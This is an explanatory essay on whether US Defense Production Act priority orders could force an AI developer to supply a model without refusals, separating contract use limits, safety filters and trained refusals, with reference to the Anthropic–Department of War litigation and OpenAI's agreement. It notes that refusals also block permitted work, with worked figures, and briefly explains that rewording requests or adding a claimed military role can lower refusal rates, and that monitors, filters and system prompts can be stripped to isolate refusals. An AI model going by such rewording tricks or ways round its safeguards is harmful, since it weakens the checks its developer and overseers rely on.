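# Model refusals and contract terms under US priority-order law

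## Priority orders and how an AI model comes to refuse

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, so that the president could direct private industry for national defence. Title I lets the government move its own orders ahead of a company's other work and, on some readings, make a company accept an order it would rather refuse. An AI model is an unusual thing to buy this way because the contract, as with any licensed software, sets only some of the limits on what a customer can do with it. Others come from the model's learned behaviour, which the contract may not mention.

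Suppose the Defense Department buys access to a large language model, a program that answers written requests, from an American company. The contract contains a use limit, which is a promise not to use the model for a stated purpose. In this case, the department promises not to use it to choose targets for weapons that fire without human approval. The department then orders the same model under Title I without the use limit, and the company accepts. When an officer asks the model to rank a list of sites for an autonomous strike, the model declines. The company and the department could then disagree about whether the order was filled. The company can argue that it delivered the model the department asked for, which has always declined such requests. The department can respond that it ordered a model for every lawful purpose and received one that works for some of them.

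No court has ruled on such a case, and no such order is known, although in February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A lawyer has to work from the statute, a Commerce Department regulation, and arguments by analogy from other laws.

### The powers in Title I

The main powers come from a single sentence, § 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Priority in contracts and orders*), which has two numbered clauses. Clause (1) lets the president require that work under contracts and orders he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over work under any other contract. He may also require any person he finds capable of the work to accept and perform such orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority". The clause excludes employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to draft a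 company's engineers. Clause (2), the allocation power, lets the president direct who gets materials, services and facilities, and how much of them, "upon such conditions" as he deems necessary or appropriate.

The three powers are thus priority, compelled acceptance and allocation. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes the priority power as queue-jumping. Applied to a model, it gives the government the same product as everyone else, only sooner, and agencies already use it regularly for software and IT services. He groups compelled acceptance with allocation as powers that go much further and that courts have hardly tested. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since, except for medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

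The statute ties the power to make a company accept an order to priority, placing it in clause (1) after the words about assuring priority. A supplier can argue that Congress therefore meant only to stop firms from avoiding priority by declining orders, not to let the president dictate what they make. The government can reply that the text sets no such limit on the power to require "acceptance and performance" from anyone capable of the work. Both readings are reasonable. If the government wanted to rewrite a supplier's terms, it would most like to rely on the words about conditions, but those appear only in clause (2).

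Subsection (b) bars the president from using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. President Trump made such a finding for protective equipment and ventilators in Executive Order 13909 of March 2020. One agency's order for access to one model does not control general distribution, so the restriction would not apply. A direction to hand over most of a developer's computing capacity, leaving its paying customers without service, would come much closer to controlling general distribution.

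### What makes an order a rated order

Presidents have delegated most of this work. For industrial products the Commerce Department runs it, through the priorities regulation, 15 C.F.R. Part 700, officially the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An order that carries an official priority rating under this regulation is a rated order. As the Code of Federal Regulations stood in May 2025, § 700.12 required four elements:

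1. A priority rating, which consists of the letters DO or DX and a symbol for the programme. A1 stands for aircraft, for example, and A7 for electronics. The symbol carries no rank of its own.
2. A delivery date or dates. "As soon as possible" is not a date. An umbrella contract may leave the dates to later purchase orders, and each of those counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it.
3. The signature, by hand or digital, of someone with authority to sign rated orders. By signing, that person certifies that the regulation authorises the order and that the buyer is following it.
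4. A statement that this is a rated order for national defence use and that the recipient must follow Part 700.

Certain emergency preparedness orders need a further element. A company lawyer should check all of this against the latest wording, since the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, flagged changes to Part 700, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the first half of July 2026.

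None of the four elements concerns what the buyer may do with the product. A rated order is an ordinary purchase order with a rating, a date, a signature and a warning attached, so whether it limits use depends on its ordinary terms. The second element, the delivery date, also fits a hosted model rather awkwardly, because access runs for months instead of being delivered on a set day like a tank. The provision for umbrella contracts looks like the natural solution, since it allows dated purchase orders under a yearly agreement.

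According to *Government’s Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021), a guide by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, DX orders rank equally with one another and ahead of DO orders, and both rank ahead of unrated orders. Suppose a developer's servers can run only one large job next week, and it has an unrated commercial order from last year, a DO order and a DX order. The DX job runs first, then the DO job, and the commercial customer waits, however early it signed. If two orders have equal rank, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, regardless of which arrived first. A company that still can't resolve the conflict must promptly ask the government for "special priorities assistance", the regulation's term.

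This kind of preference burdens a supplier only when capacity is short, because § 700.14 requires a company to rearrange its schedule only if it would otherwise miss a rated order's delivery date. A shipyard with one dry dock would quickly be affected, but a developer that can serve a government department and a million other customers at the same time may see little effect unless the department wants a great deal of computing. A dispute about a model is therefore likely to be less about scheduling than about whether the developer must accept the order and on what terms. A company must accept a rated order, with certain exceptions. By default, for example, it may reject an order for something it does not supply.

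Commerce set out a separate procedure for allocation in the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014). Under the eCFR text of July 2026, an allocation order must describe the required action in detail, including how it relates to DX, DO and unrated orders, and must give specific start and end dates. An order that goes directly to a company must also carry a certifying statement and a signature. The policy in § 700.30 matters more here, because it reserves allocation for when supply is too short for priority ratings to meet the defence need, or when the ratings themselves would cause severe and prolonged disruption. So a contracting officer cannot simply write the statute's words about conditions into a purchase order. Commerce would have to find that one of those situations exists, or change its rule. A model that anyone can pay to use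 seems unlikely to be in short supply, though a model without refusals might be.

### Whether a model is something the government can order

Clause (1) of § 4511(a) applies to contracts and orders without listing products, so it covers a contract for an AI model. The definitions matter more for allocation, which reaches only "materials, services, and facilities", and for the regulation, which Commerce wrote in terms of "items". The long-standing definition of an item in § 700.8 is very broad and includes products of any kind, technical information, processes and services.

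The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, § 4552, defines "materials" to include raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply, along with "any technical information or services ancillary to the use" of those things. It defines "services" to include any effort needed for, or incidental to, certain activities. These activities include the development, production, delivery or use of an industrial resource or a critical technology item. In 2009, Congress added "other national defense programs and activities" to the list.

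A hosted model fits best under services. The company runs the model on its own or rented computers, and the government sends requests and receives answers over a network. This is clearly an effort incidental to a defence programme. The government could also rely on the entry for critical technology items, but that takes an extra step. A critical technology item is a material that employs or derives from a critical technology, and the definition of critical technology refers to technologies that the president designates as essential to national defence. Designating AI would strengthen the argument, but the 2009 services entry makes a designation unnecessary.

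The allocation clause covered only "materials and facilities" until 1991, when Congress added services. A developer arguing that the Act is about physical goods such as steel and tanks has to explain why Congress twice amended it to extend beyond such goods.

Delivery of the weights raises a different question, which is whether they are a "material". The weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that are set in training and determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file that a company could copy onto the government's own machines. The terms "products" and "items of supply" are broad enough to include software, and the definition is not expressly exhaustive. However, these terms appear alongside minerals and metals, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. The phrase "technical information" helps the government less than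 it first appears to, because Congress neither defined it separately nor listed it as a material in its own right. The definition covers technical information only when it is ancillary to the use of another material, as a manual is to a radar set. The weights make up most of the model itself, so they are not ancillary in this way. The government has a stronger argument that they are a product or, where the model runs inside a weapon system, a component.

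Hosted access and delivery of the model's weights differ more in practice than in law. With hosted access, the company can change the model's version, keep its safety filters (software around the model that blocks certain requests or outputs) and see at least some of what the customer does. Once the weights are on government machines, the company may be unable to do any of this, and the government or another contractor could retrain the model. Many developers never sell their weights for this reason, and such a developer can say that an order for weights is for something it does not supply. If an order for "the model" does not specify the form of supply, that may lead to a dispute before the question of refusals comes up.

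Congress defined "facilities" to include all types of buildings and structures, and services relating to their use. A data centre is a building, so the government might use this term to reach the computing capacity a model runs on, even if a court doubted that the law covered the model itself.

The only precedent for applying the Act to AI is a modest one, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded. It required AI companies to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults. Rozenshtein points out that the order rested on Title VII, which contains the Act's information-gathering power, and not on Title I. The order makes it harder for a developer to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether. It does little to settle whether the government may compel delivery, because a duty to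 report on a product is very different from a duty to sell it.

The European Union has its own priority-order rules, but they fit AI models poorly. Under the Chips Act of 2023, the European Commission can require certain chip plants to prioritize crisis-relevant products during a declared semiconductor crisis. This power covers the hardware a model runs on but not the model itself. Regulation 2024/2747, on emergencies in the internal market, provides for priority-rated requests for crisis-relevant supplies, but it would cover a model only on an untested and rather strained reading.

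### Whether the Act is in force

Title I is temporary. Congress sets its expiry date in § 4564(a) and has changed it many times. This autumn, Congress moved the date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December 2026.

A stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, made the change. Its Section 2004, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full, replaces the old date with the new one. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the measure by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, the House cleared it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and it became law the following day. The December date reached the general press on 18 September, in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). The article also reported President Trump's view that the Act already gives the government power over AI threats,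 and experts' warning that nobody has tested such tools on frontier models.

On 7 December 2026, the Act was in force but due to expire in four days. The last extension was part of a funding bill, and the next may well be too, but Cohen (2026) reported that day in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had ended the weekend without a funding deal. Anyone who receives a rated order after 11 December should first check whether § 4511 is still in force.

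A lapse would not remove every power to compel a supplier. The authority line of Part 700 (eCFR, September 2025) also cites older statutes, including 50 U.S.C. § 3816, from the Selective Service Act of 1948. That section lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. Under the text on GovInfo, the government must tell the recipient that it is ordering under the section and must leave small businesses a fair share of the orders. The older power would be a weak substitute because a commercial model hosted for the general public is neither an article nor exclusive to the armed forces.

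The longer-term proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688, 2026), would extend the expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. Members introduced it on 25 February 2026, and the House Financial Services Committee reported it on 15 April by 41 votes to none. It had no companion bill in the Senate by 13 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

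The bill would make several changes to Title I. It would strike "or appropriate" from § 4511(a) but keep "upon such conditions". The president would then have to deem an order necessary to national defence, whereas he can now issue one he deems merely appropriate. A developer whose competitors offer a comparable model on the government's terms would have a stronger argument against an order, though the president would still make the judgement. The maximum fine for disobedience would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which a leading AI company could easily pay.

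The Congressional Research Service writes in its summary of the bill that the president could invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill places those conditions in subsection (b), which concerns control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, along with a one-year limit and a possible 180-day extension. Under the bill's wording, a rated order from one department to one developer would need no declared emergency, so a company that relied on the summary could be unprepared for such an order.

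A less conspicuous clause may matter more to AI developers than any of these. It would let agencies with delegated powers under Title I waive or revise "relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies. If the bill's definition of those technologies includes AI, an agency might try to waive the parts of Part 700 that favour suppliers, including their default right to reject orders for items they do not supply.

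### Where refusals come from

A language model generates text one piece at a time. It uses its weights and all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces a refusal in the same way as a recipe or a sonnet.

In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting each next piece of text in an enormous collection. After this stage, the model has little tendency to refuse. If asked how to make a nerve agent, it tends to continue the text in whatever way seems likely, which may be an answer, a second question or the opening of a thriller. The developer then trains it further on example requests, each paired with a response to imitate, some of which are refusals. In a later stage, usually reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to the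 same request, and people or another model grade them, often against written guidelines. An algorithm then shifts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. If graders reward refusals to help with attacks, the model comes to refuse such requests often. The result is a trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline certain requests that is stored in the weights.

The word "tendency" is meant exactly. Write *x* for the whole text in front of the model, including any instructions from the company or the customer, and θ for the weights. The chance of a refusal is then

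P(refusal | *x*, θ) = the sum of P(*y* | *x*, θ) over every response *y* that amounts to declining.

Training changes θ to raise this sum for some requests and lower it for others, but does not normally bring it to exactly one or zero. If the chance of refusal is 98 per cent, a customer who sends the same request a thousand times can expect about twenty answers. A developer can make the model always pick the most likely next piece, and then the same text will ordinarily produce the same response. But a reworded request is a different *x* with its own probability of refusal, and so is the original request with a sentence added in front saying that the user is a military analyst. This is why people can sometimes get a model to do what it has just declined to do, and why a customer's instructions can alter how often it refuses without changing the weights.

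Each step of training slightly changes a great many numbers in the model's weights, which contain no list of forbidden subjects that an engineer could open and edit. What the model learns from its examples also affects how it responds to similar requests. This is useful because nobody can write an example for every dangerous request, but it is imprecise. A model that has learned to refuse help with weapons may also decline to summarise a howitzer's maintenance manual, even though its developer never intended that refusal and no use limit forbids the task.

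In the autonomous strike case, the department's lawyers removed a sentence from a contract but did not change the model's weights, θ. The model was therefore as likely to refuse the officer's request as it would have been the day before. Neither side could have predicted how often the model would refuse by reading the contract or the weights. They would have had to send it requests of that kind many times, in many wordings, and count the refusals.

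## Sort each restriction by where it sits

In the autonomous strike example, the officer sees only that the system refused to rank the sites. The refusal may have come from the model's weights or from software that intercepted the request before it reached the model. The contract may also forbid the task, or it may not mention it.

The source of a restriction matters because the priorities regulation separates the item ordered from the terms of sale. A company may reject orders for items it does not supply. Rozenshtein notes that it may also, by default, turn away a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms. A dispute about a use limit is therefore about terms, while one about a trained refusal looks more like a dispute about the item, although the government has reasons to resist that description.

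The table classifies each restriction by who can waive it, who enforces it, whether it acts before or after the use, whether the supplier must see the use, and what someone would have to change to remove it. The last two rows cover Claude, mainly using facts from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August in Anthropic's suit against the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. Claude Gov is the set of models the department has used for national security work since March 2025.

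| | Use limit | Safety filter | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Contract or usage policy | Software around the model | Weights |
| Who can waive it | The company, by agreement | Whoever controls the settings | Nobody, by words alone |
| Who enforces it | The company, by complaint, claim or termination | Whoever runs the software | No person: the refusal is the model's output |
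| When it acts | Usually after the use | Before an answer arrives, or later if it only keeps records | While the model produces its response |
| Must the supplier see the use? | Yes, or learn of it some other way | No, but the software must process it | No |
| What must change to remove it | The agreement | The software or its settings | The weights |
| Commercial Claude | General usage policy | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Present, from training |
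| Claude Gov | Looser policy that still bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Records risk scores but cannot intervene | Extent not measured by the court |

Lin took the technical facts from declarations by two Anthropic executives, so they are the company's own account. The government had a strong interest in contradicting them but offered no contrary evidence. It also backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic could access models already running on the department's systems.

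### Use limits

Anthropic's usage policy lists things that customers agree not to do with Claude. By January 2026, the version that bound the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the two bans shown in the table. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see what the department did with the model. A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic under a different statute. It also described the core of the dispute as "contractual", in an opinion that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length.

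The bans that Anthropic and the department fought over were promises about how Claude Gov would be used. Lin made no finding that the model would have declined a request to pick a target.

The party that receives a promise can release the other party from it. The March 2026 version of the policy, archived in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic changed the policy again, effective 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*, so a lawyer needs to check which version the contract incorporates.

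Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Such a call would have changed what the contract permitted, but not how the deployed model responded.

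Enforcement usually comes after the use, and only if the company finds out about it. A supplier that cannot see how its model is being used can do little more than ask. In a conversation with one of the department's software vendors, an Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's role in a military operation. The government identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection.

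A supplier's remedies are slow even when it can prove a breach. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a federal contractor must typically keep performing while it pursues a claim, and usually wins only money. Under an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible instrument outside the main procurement rules, the contractor lacks the standard disputes process unless the parties write one in. Termination withdraws the technology, but only after the customer has used it for the forbidden purpose.

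### Safety filters

Anthropic monitors the commercial version of Claude with software that detects activity the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. This monitor cannot block a request or alter an answer, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The monitor therefore hardly restricts use, though its records could become evidence in a dispute about a use limit if the department disclosed them.

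OpenAI describes a much stronger arrangement for its own Pentagon agreement. In Tillipman's account, the company says it supplies its models only through the cloud, controls access and monitoring, keeps security-cleared staff involved, and can update its classifiers, which are programs that sort requests or outputs into categories. Such a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, and the supplier can tighten the restriction after the customer has accepted the service. A contracting officer should ask who can change the filter and whether they need the department's consent.

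### Trained refusals

Anthropic cannot waive a trained refusal by letter. The Claude models on the department's systems are static, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut them down once they are deployed. It also cannot patch a model like ordinary software, so to change a model's behaviour it trains a new one to replace it.

The department and outside cloud providers run their own tests before the department approves each new model. They send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the responses with those from other models and from people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and it cannot view the department's prompts. A trained refusal can therefore operate without Anthropic seeing it, but the department may discover it before relying on the model.

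Claude Gov's refusals seem to differ from the commercial product's. Lin's earlier order of March 2026, reposted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, describes different safeguards and mentions that Claude Gov can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The law firm Jones Walker describes Claude Gov as fine-tuned (trained further) by Anthropic for national security work, with fewer restrictions. Neither source gives a refusal rate, so a lawyer cannot infer from them how the model would respond to a particular targeting request.

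Some refusals are hard to place. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version of the model. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court record contains no sign that the CDC had broken a promise, and Lin did not decide whether a filter or the weights had caused the refusals.

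A technician with enough access could usually find out where a restriction sits by sending the same request repeatedly, first with the filter on and then with it off. If the refusals persist, the technician can also remove the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or customer places ahead of the user's text. Frazier (2026) notes in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution* that these instructions can meaningfully affect a model's behaviour. Refusals that continue without the filter or the system prompt come from the weights.

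A system prompt fits the scheme imperfectly. It is text that works only because training has made the model likely to follow instructions. But someone can delete it without changing the weights, so it belongs with the safety filters for questions of waiver and removal.

A refusal also differs from an inability. Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. If that was right, a version that never refused could still choose targets badly, because removing refusals does not improve a model's answers. An order for a model without refusals therefore differs from an order for a model that can do the job.

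The same rule can sit in more than one place. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. If a company trains its model to refuse such work, bans it in its usage policy and blocks it with a filter, a lawyer should list three restrictions. Deleting the policy clause would leave the filter and the trained refusal in place.

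### Promises and product characteristics

The words "no autonomous targeting" in a contract could mean that the department promises not to use the model that way, or that the company is selling a model that does not do it. One way to tell is to ask who could break the term. The customer breaks a use limit by using the model for the forbidden purpose. An officer does not break any term by getting a refusal from the model. If anyone is at fault for the refusal, it is the seller, for delivering a model that differs from the one it agreed to supply.

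Lawyers also distinguish promises from conditions. Breaking a promise gives the other side a claim, usually for damages. A condition is an event that must happen before a party has to perform its side of the contract. If a licence depends on the customer staying within certain uses, a use outside them may be unlicensed and infringe copyright. Such a condition helps a developer less against the United States than against a company, because 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) generally limits the copyright owner to a claim for compensation.

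Product characteristics come under the law of description and conformity. The usual starting point is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under § 2-313, a description that forms part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty that the goods will match it, and a sample can do the same. Section 2-601 generally lets the buyer of a single delivery reject goods that fail "in any respect" to conform to the contract.

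If the department orders a named version of Claude Gov and the company delivers that version, the delivery conforms because the model's refusals are part of the product described in the contract. If the company instead agreed to supply a model that performs every lawful task, the same refusals could make the delivery defective and put the company in breach. Even then, the refusals would not become a promise by the customer.

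Testing by the department could strengthen the company's position. Section 2-316 removes implied warranties for defects that a buyer's examination before the contract should have revealed. Under § 2-606, a buyer accepts goods if, after a reasonable chance to inspect them, the buyer signals that it will keep them. A department that tried its own targeting prompts, met refusals and approved the model anyway would struggle to reject it later on that ground. But if the company knew what the department needed the model for and the department relied on the company's expertise, § 2-315 implies a warranty that the goods suit that purpose, unless the contract excludes it.

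These rules fit a hosted model imperfectly. Article 2 of the UCC covers movable goods, and a customer who sends requests to a distant server receives none. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but access to software on someone else's computers looks more like a service. The common law test for services is usually whether the seller substantially performed. A handful of refusals in a year of useful work might fall short of perfect delivery of goods but still count as substantial performance of a service contract. The UCC is only a guide here, because federal law governs contracts with the federal government.

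The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software* requires agencies to buy commercial software under the licences customarily offered to the public, where they comply with federal law and meet the government's needs. The rewritten Part 12, published as *FAR Overhaul*, moves the rule to § 12.107 in nearly the same words, and the Defense Department has adopted the rewrite through *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*. The Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *227.7202-1 Policy* sets a similar rule for defence purchases.

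A developer can cite these rules to show that a use limit in its standard licence is an ordinary commercial term. The rules do not oblige the government to accept the limit, since an agency can argue that a licence banning a military task does not satisfy its needs. The developer's case is harder to make for Claude Gov because its terms include a special government addendum, which is hard to call a licence customarily provided to the public.

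Section 12.212 also generally does not require sellers to grant customers the right to modify their software. This protects trained refusals indirectly, because a customer needs that right to retrain the weights. It is unclear whether weights count as "computer software", because the regulation's definition covers instructions that cause a computer to perform an operation but excludes databases, and a file of several billion numbers partly resembles both. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a hosted service, since the customer may never receive a copy to license. None of these rules applies automatically to an Other Transaction agreement, the form that Tillipman reports for Anthropic's $200 million award of July 2025.

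### Judging a refusal by its effect

A contracting officer may find this classification too convenient for the company. If a use limit and a trained refusal both prevent the department from getting an answer, the officer has little reason to care about the difference. On this view, a refusal is a use limit enforced by software, and an order that removes the contractual limit should remove the refusal too. Otherwise a developer could drop a ban from its contract and train the same ban into its next model.

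The department's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum directs it to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks the phrase covers technical guardrails and refusal behaviour as well as contract terms. However, the memorandum is an instruction about what to buy and does not by itself change what an existing contract describes.

The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives the effect-based view some judicial support. The majority wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by the trade association CCIA. But the majority was interpreting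 the phrase "supply chain risk", and a product can pose a risk to its buyer even if it matches its description exactly.

The majority also reasoned that a dispute over the contractual bans had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. That inference is incomplete, because such a dispute might lead Anthropic to object or to withhold its next model, but it would not change the weights of a static model already in use.

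The worry about moving a ban into the weights is more serious. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. The department's testing partly addresses this worry. If one version performs a task and its successor refuses, anyone who sends both the same prompts can see the change, and the older version is good evidence that the company can supply a model without the refusal. Tests might still miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances.

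An effect-based rule would also be too broad. A model that translates Pashto badly deprives the department of useful work, but nobody would call that a contract term. The government would have to limit its rule to refusals that express the supplier's policy, so it would again have to ask why the model refuses. Even then, the rule would treat a product characteristic as a contract term. Anthropic may do the reverse. Rozenshtein expects the company to argue that its contractual restrictions are part of what Claude is as a commercial service, so that Claude without them is a product it does not sell.

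### Copy protection and speed governors

Older technologies make the effect-based view look natural. Copy protection stops a customer from making copies the licence forbids, and a speed governor stops a lorry from exceeding the limit its hirer agreed to. In both cases, the device seems to be the contract term in another form.

Courts have nevertheless treated a contractual ban differently from the software that enforces it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's terms of use banned such programs, and its Warden software detected them. The court held that the ban was a promise and not a condition of the licence, so players who broke it did not infringe copyright merely by doing so. But it held the program's maker liable under a separate federal statute for selling a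 tool that got around Warden.

The comparison with a trained refusal is weaker still. A governor measures speed, which is what the rule restricts, and it works in nearly the same way every time. A model refuses only with some probability. Suppose the department sends 1,000 requests, of which 50 would break the use limit. If the model refuses 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, it blocks 45 forbidden requests and answers five. It also refuses 19 of the 950 permitted requests, so about 30 per cent of its refusals stop work that the contract allows. If only five of the 1,000 requests were forbidden, about 80 per cent of its refusals would stop permitted work.

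Better training could reduce both kinds of error, but some errors would remain because a use limit often depends on facts outside the request. The ban in the example applies only to weapons that fire without human approval. The officer could send the same list of sites in the same words whether or not a person would review the strike, and the model would be equally likely to refuse.

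## Check whether an agreement has made refusals a contract term

Removing a use limit doesn't change the model's weights, but a contract can also address the model's behaviour directly. In the autonomous strike example, the department and the developer might agree that the model will rank the sites or that it may decline to, or they might leave the question unaddressed and dispute it later. A priority rating adds no performance requirements, so a lawyer has to read the purchase order and any agreement it incorporates.

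Trained behaviour can become a term in four main ways. The table gives invented wording for each.

| Form of term | Possible wording | If the model declines to rank the sites |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Version 4, which declines requests to select targets" | The buyer received what it ordered |
| Performance standard or warranty | "The model will complete 95 per cent of the tasks in Annex B" | Breach if the total falls below 95 per cent, usually with a chance to fix it |
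| Reserved right of the supplier | "The supplier may set and change all safeguards" | The buyer accepted that this could happen |
| Duty not to refuse | "The model must not decline any lawful request" | Breach at the first refusal, unless the contract excuses some |

Several of these can appear in one contract. A company might sell Version 4 and also warrant that the model will complete 95 per cent of a list made up largely of targeting tasks. It would then have promised something its product does not do. Courts usually try to give effect to both terms and let the specific one prevail over the general, but relying on that would be unwise.

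A performance standard must also specify how to count refusals. Suppose a contract requires 90 per cent accuracy on 500 test questions, and the model declines 40, answers the other 460 and gets 440 right. Its accuracy is 88 per cent of all the questions, which would put the company in breach, but nearly 96 per cent of the questions it answered, which would meet the standard.

### Permission to use and a promise of performance

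An any-lawful-use clause permits the government to use a model for every purpose the law allows. The officer who asks for a ranking of sites therefore breaks no promise, and the company cannot terminate the agreement because of the request. But the company does not, by that clause alone, promise that the model will comply, just as a firm that rents out a van for any lawful purpose does not promise that the van will carry ten tonnes. The department needs some other term before it can call a refusal a breach.

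The contract term most likely to cover refusals is probably a warranty. In its long-standing form, the standard clause for federal commercial purchases, FAR 52.212-4, makes the seller warrant that items are fit "for the particular purpose described in this contract". It also lets the government require the seller to repair or replace nonconforming goods, or to perform nonconforming services again. If the only purpose the contract describes is "any lawful purpose", the government can argue that the seller has warranted the model for every lawful use. But the clause refers to a "particular" purpose, and no product is fit for every lawful one, so a judge would probably hesitate to read a general permission as a guarantee of fitness. A statement of work that lists target analysis among the model's tasks would be much stronger evidence of a warranty, and a refusal to do that analysis would then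 look like a defect for the company to fix.

The government could also rely on the duty of good faith, which American law implies in every contract. If a company grants permission for all lawful uses and a week later installs a filter that blocks half of them, it has taken back part of what it granted. This argument works reasonably well against new restrictions, but it is weak against a refusal that the model already produced when the department tested and bought it.

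### The Pentagon and White House memoranda

The Defense Department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 made any-lawful-use clauses official policy. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the Secretary's direction to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put "standard 'any lawful use' language" into any department contract for AI services within 180 days, a deadline that fell in July. Defense One (2026) reported the same deadline but named the under secretary for research and engineering. The direction does not supply the clause's wording. It also binds officials, not suppliers, so a contract signed since July contains the clause only if someone wrote it in.

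Even if Tillipman is right that the memorandum's call for models free from usage policy constraints extends to refusals, the department still has to find such a model and describe it in the contract. The same passage orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for choosing what to buy, but a benchmark binds the supplier only if the contract adopts it.

President Trump went further in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

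These words clearly describe a filter that the supplier controls remotely. They describe a trained refusal less well, because once a static model is running on government machines, its maker may have no capability left to exercise. The same paragraph also requires agencies to adopt AI designed to be reliable, which may matter more for refusals. The memorandum defines reliable as able "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". An agency that copied this definition into a contract would have the start of a performance standard, but it would still have to state what the model was required to do.

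The memorandum does not amend existing contracts, but it directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy. The termination can be for default or for convenience, and the government can terminate for convenience even when the supplier has done nothing wrong. A developer could therefore lose its contract over its safeguards without breaching it, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year.

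### OpenAI's control of its safeguards

OpenAI announced its agreement with the department on 28 February 2026 and described an amendment on 2 March. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the operative words, which say that the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". The use must be consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The word "may" gives permission, and OpenAI does not promise in the published extracts that the model will perform a given task.

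OpenAI also says that it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the filters and other protective software it runs around the model, and that it is not supplying "non-safety trained models". Equivalent terms in the contract would largely settle the matter, because the department would have agreed to buy a safety-trained model behind filters that OpenAI can update, and so accepted that it might decline tasks. But both statements come from OpenAI's explanation of the deal, not from the contract language it reproduces. A lawyer on either side should ask for the clause itself, especially since the June memorandum tells agencies to guard against a supplier's power to update its filters.

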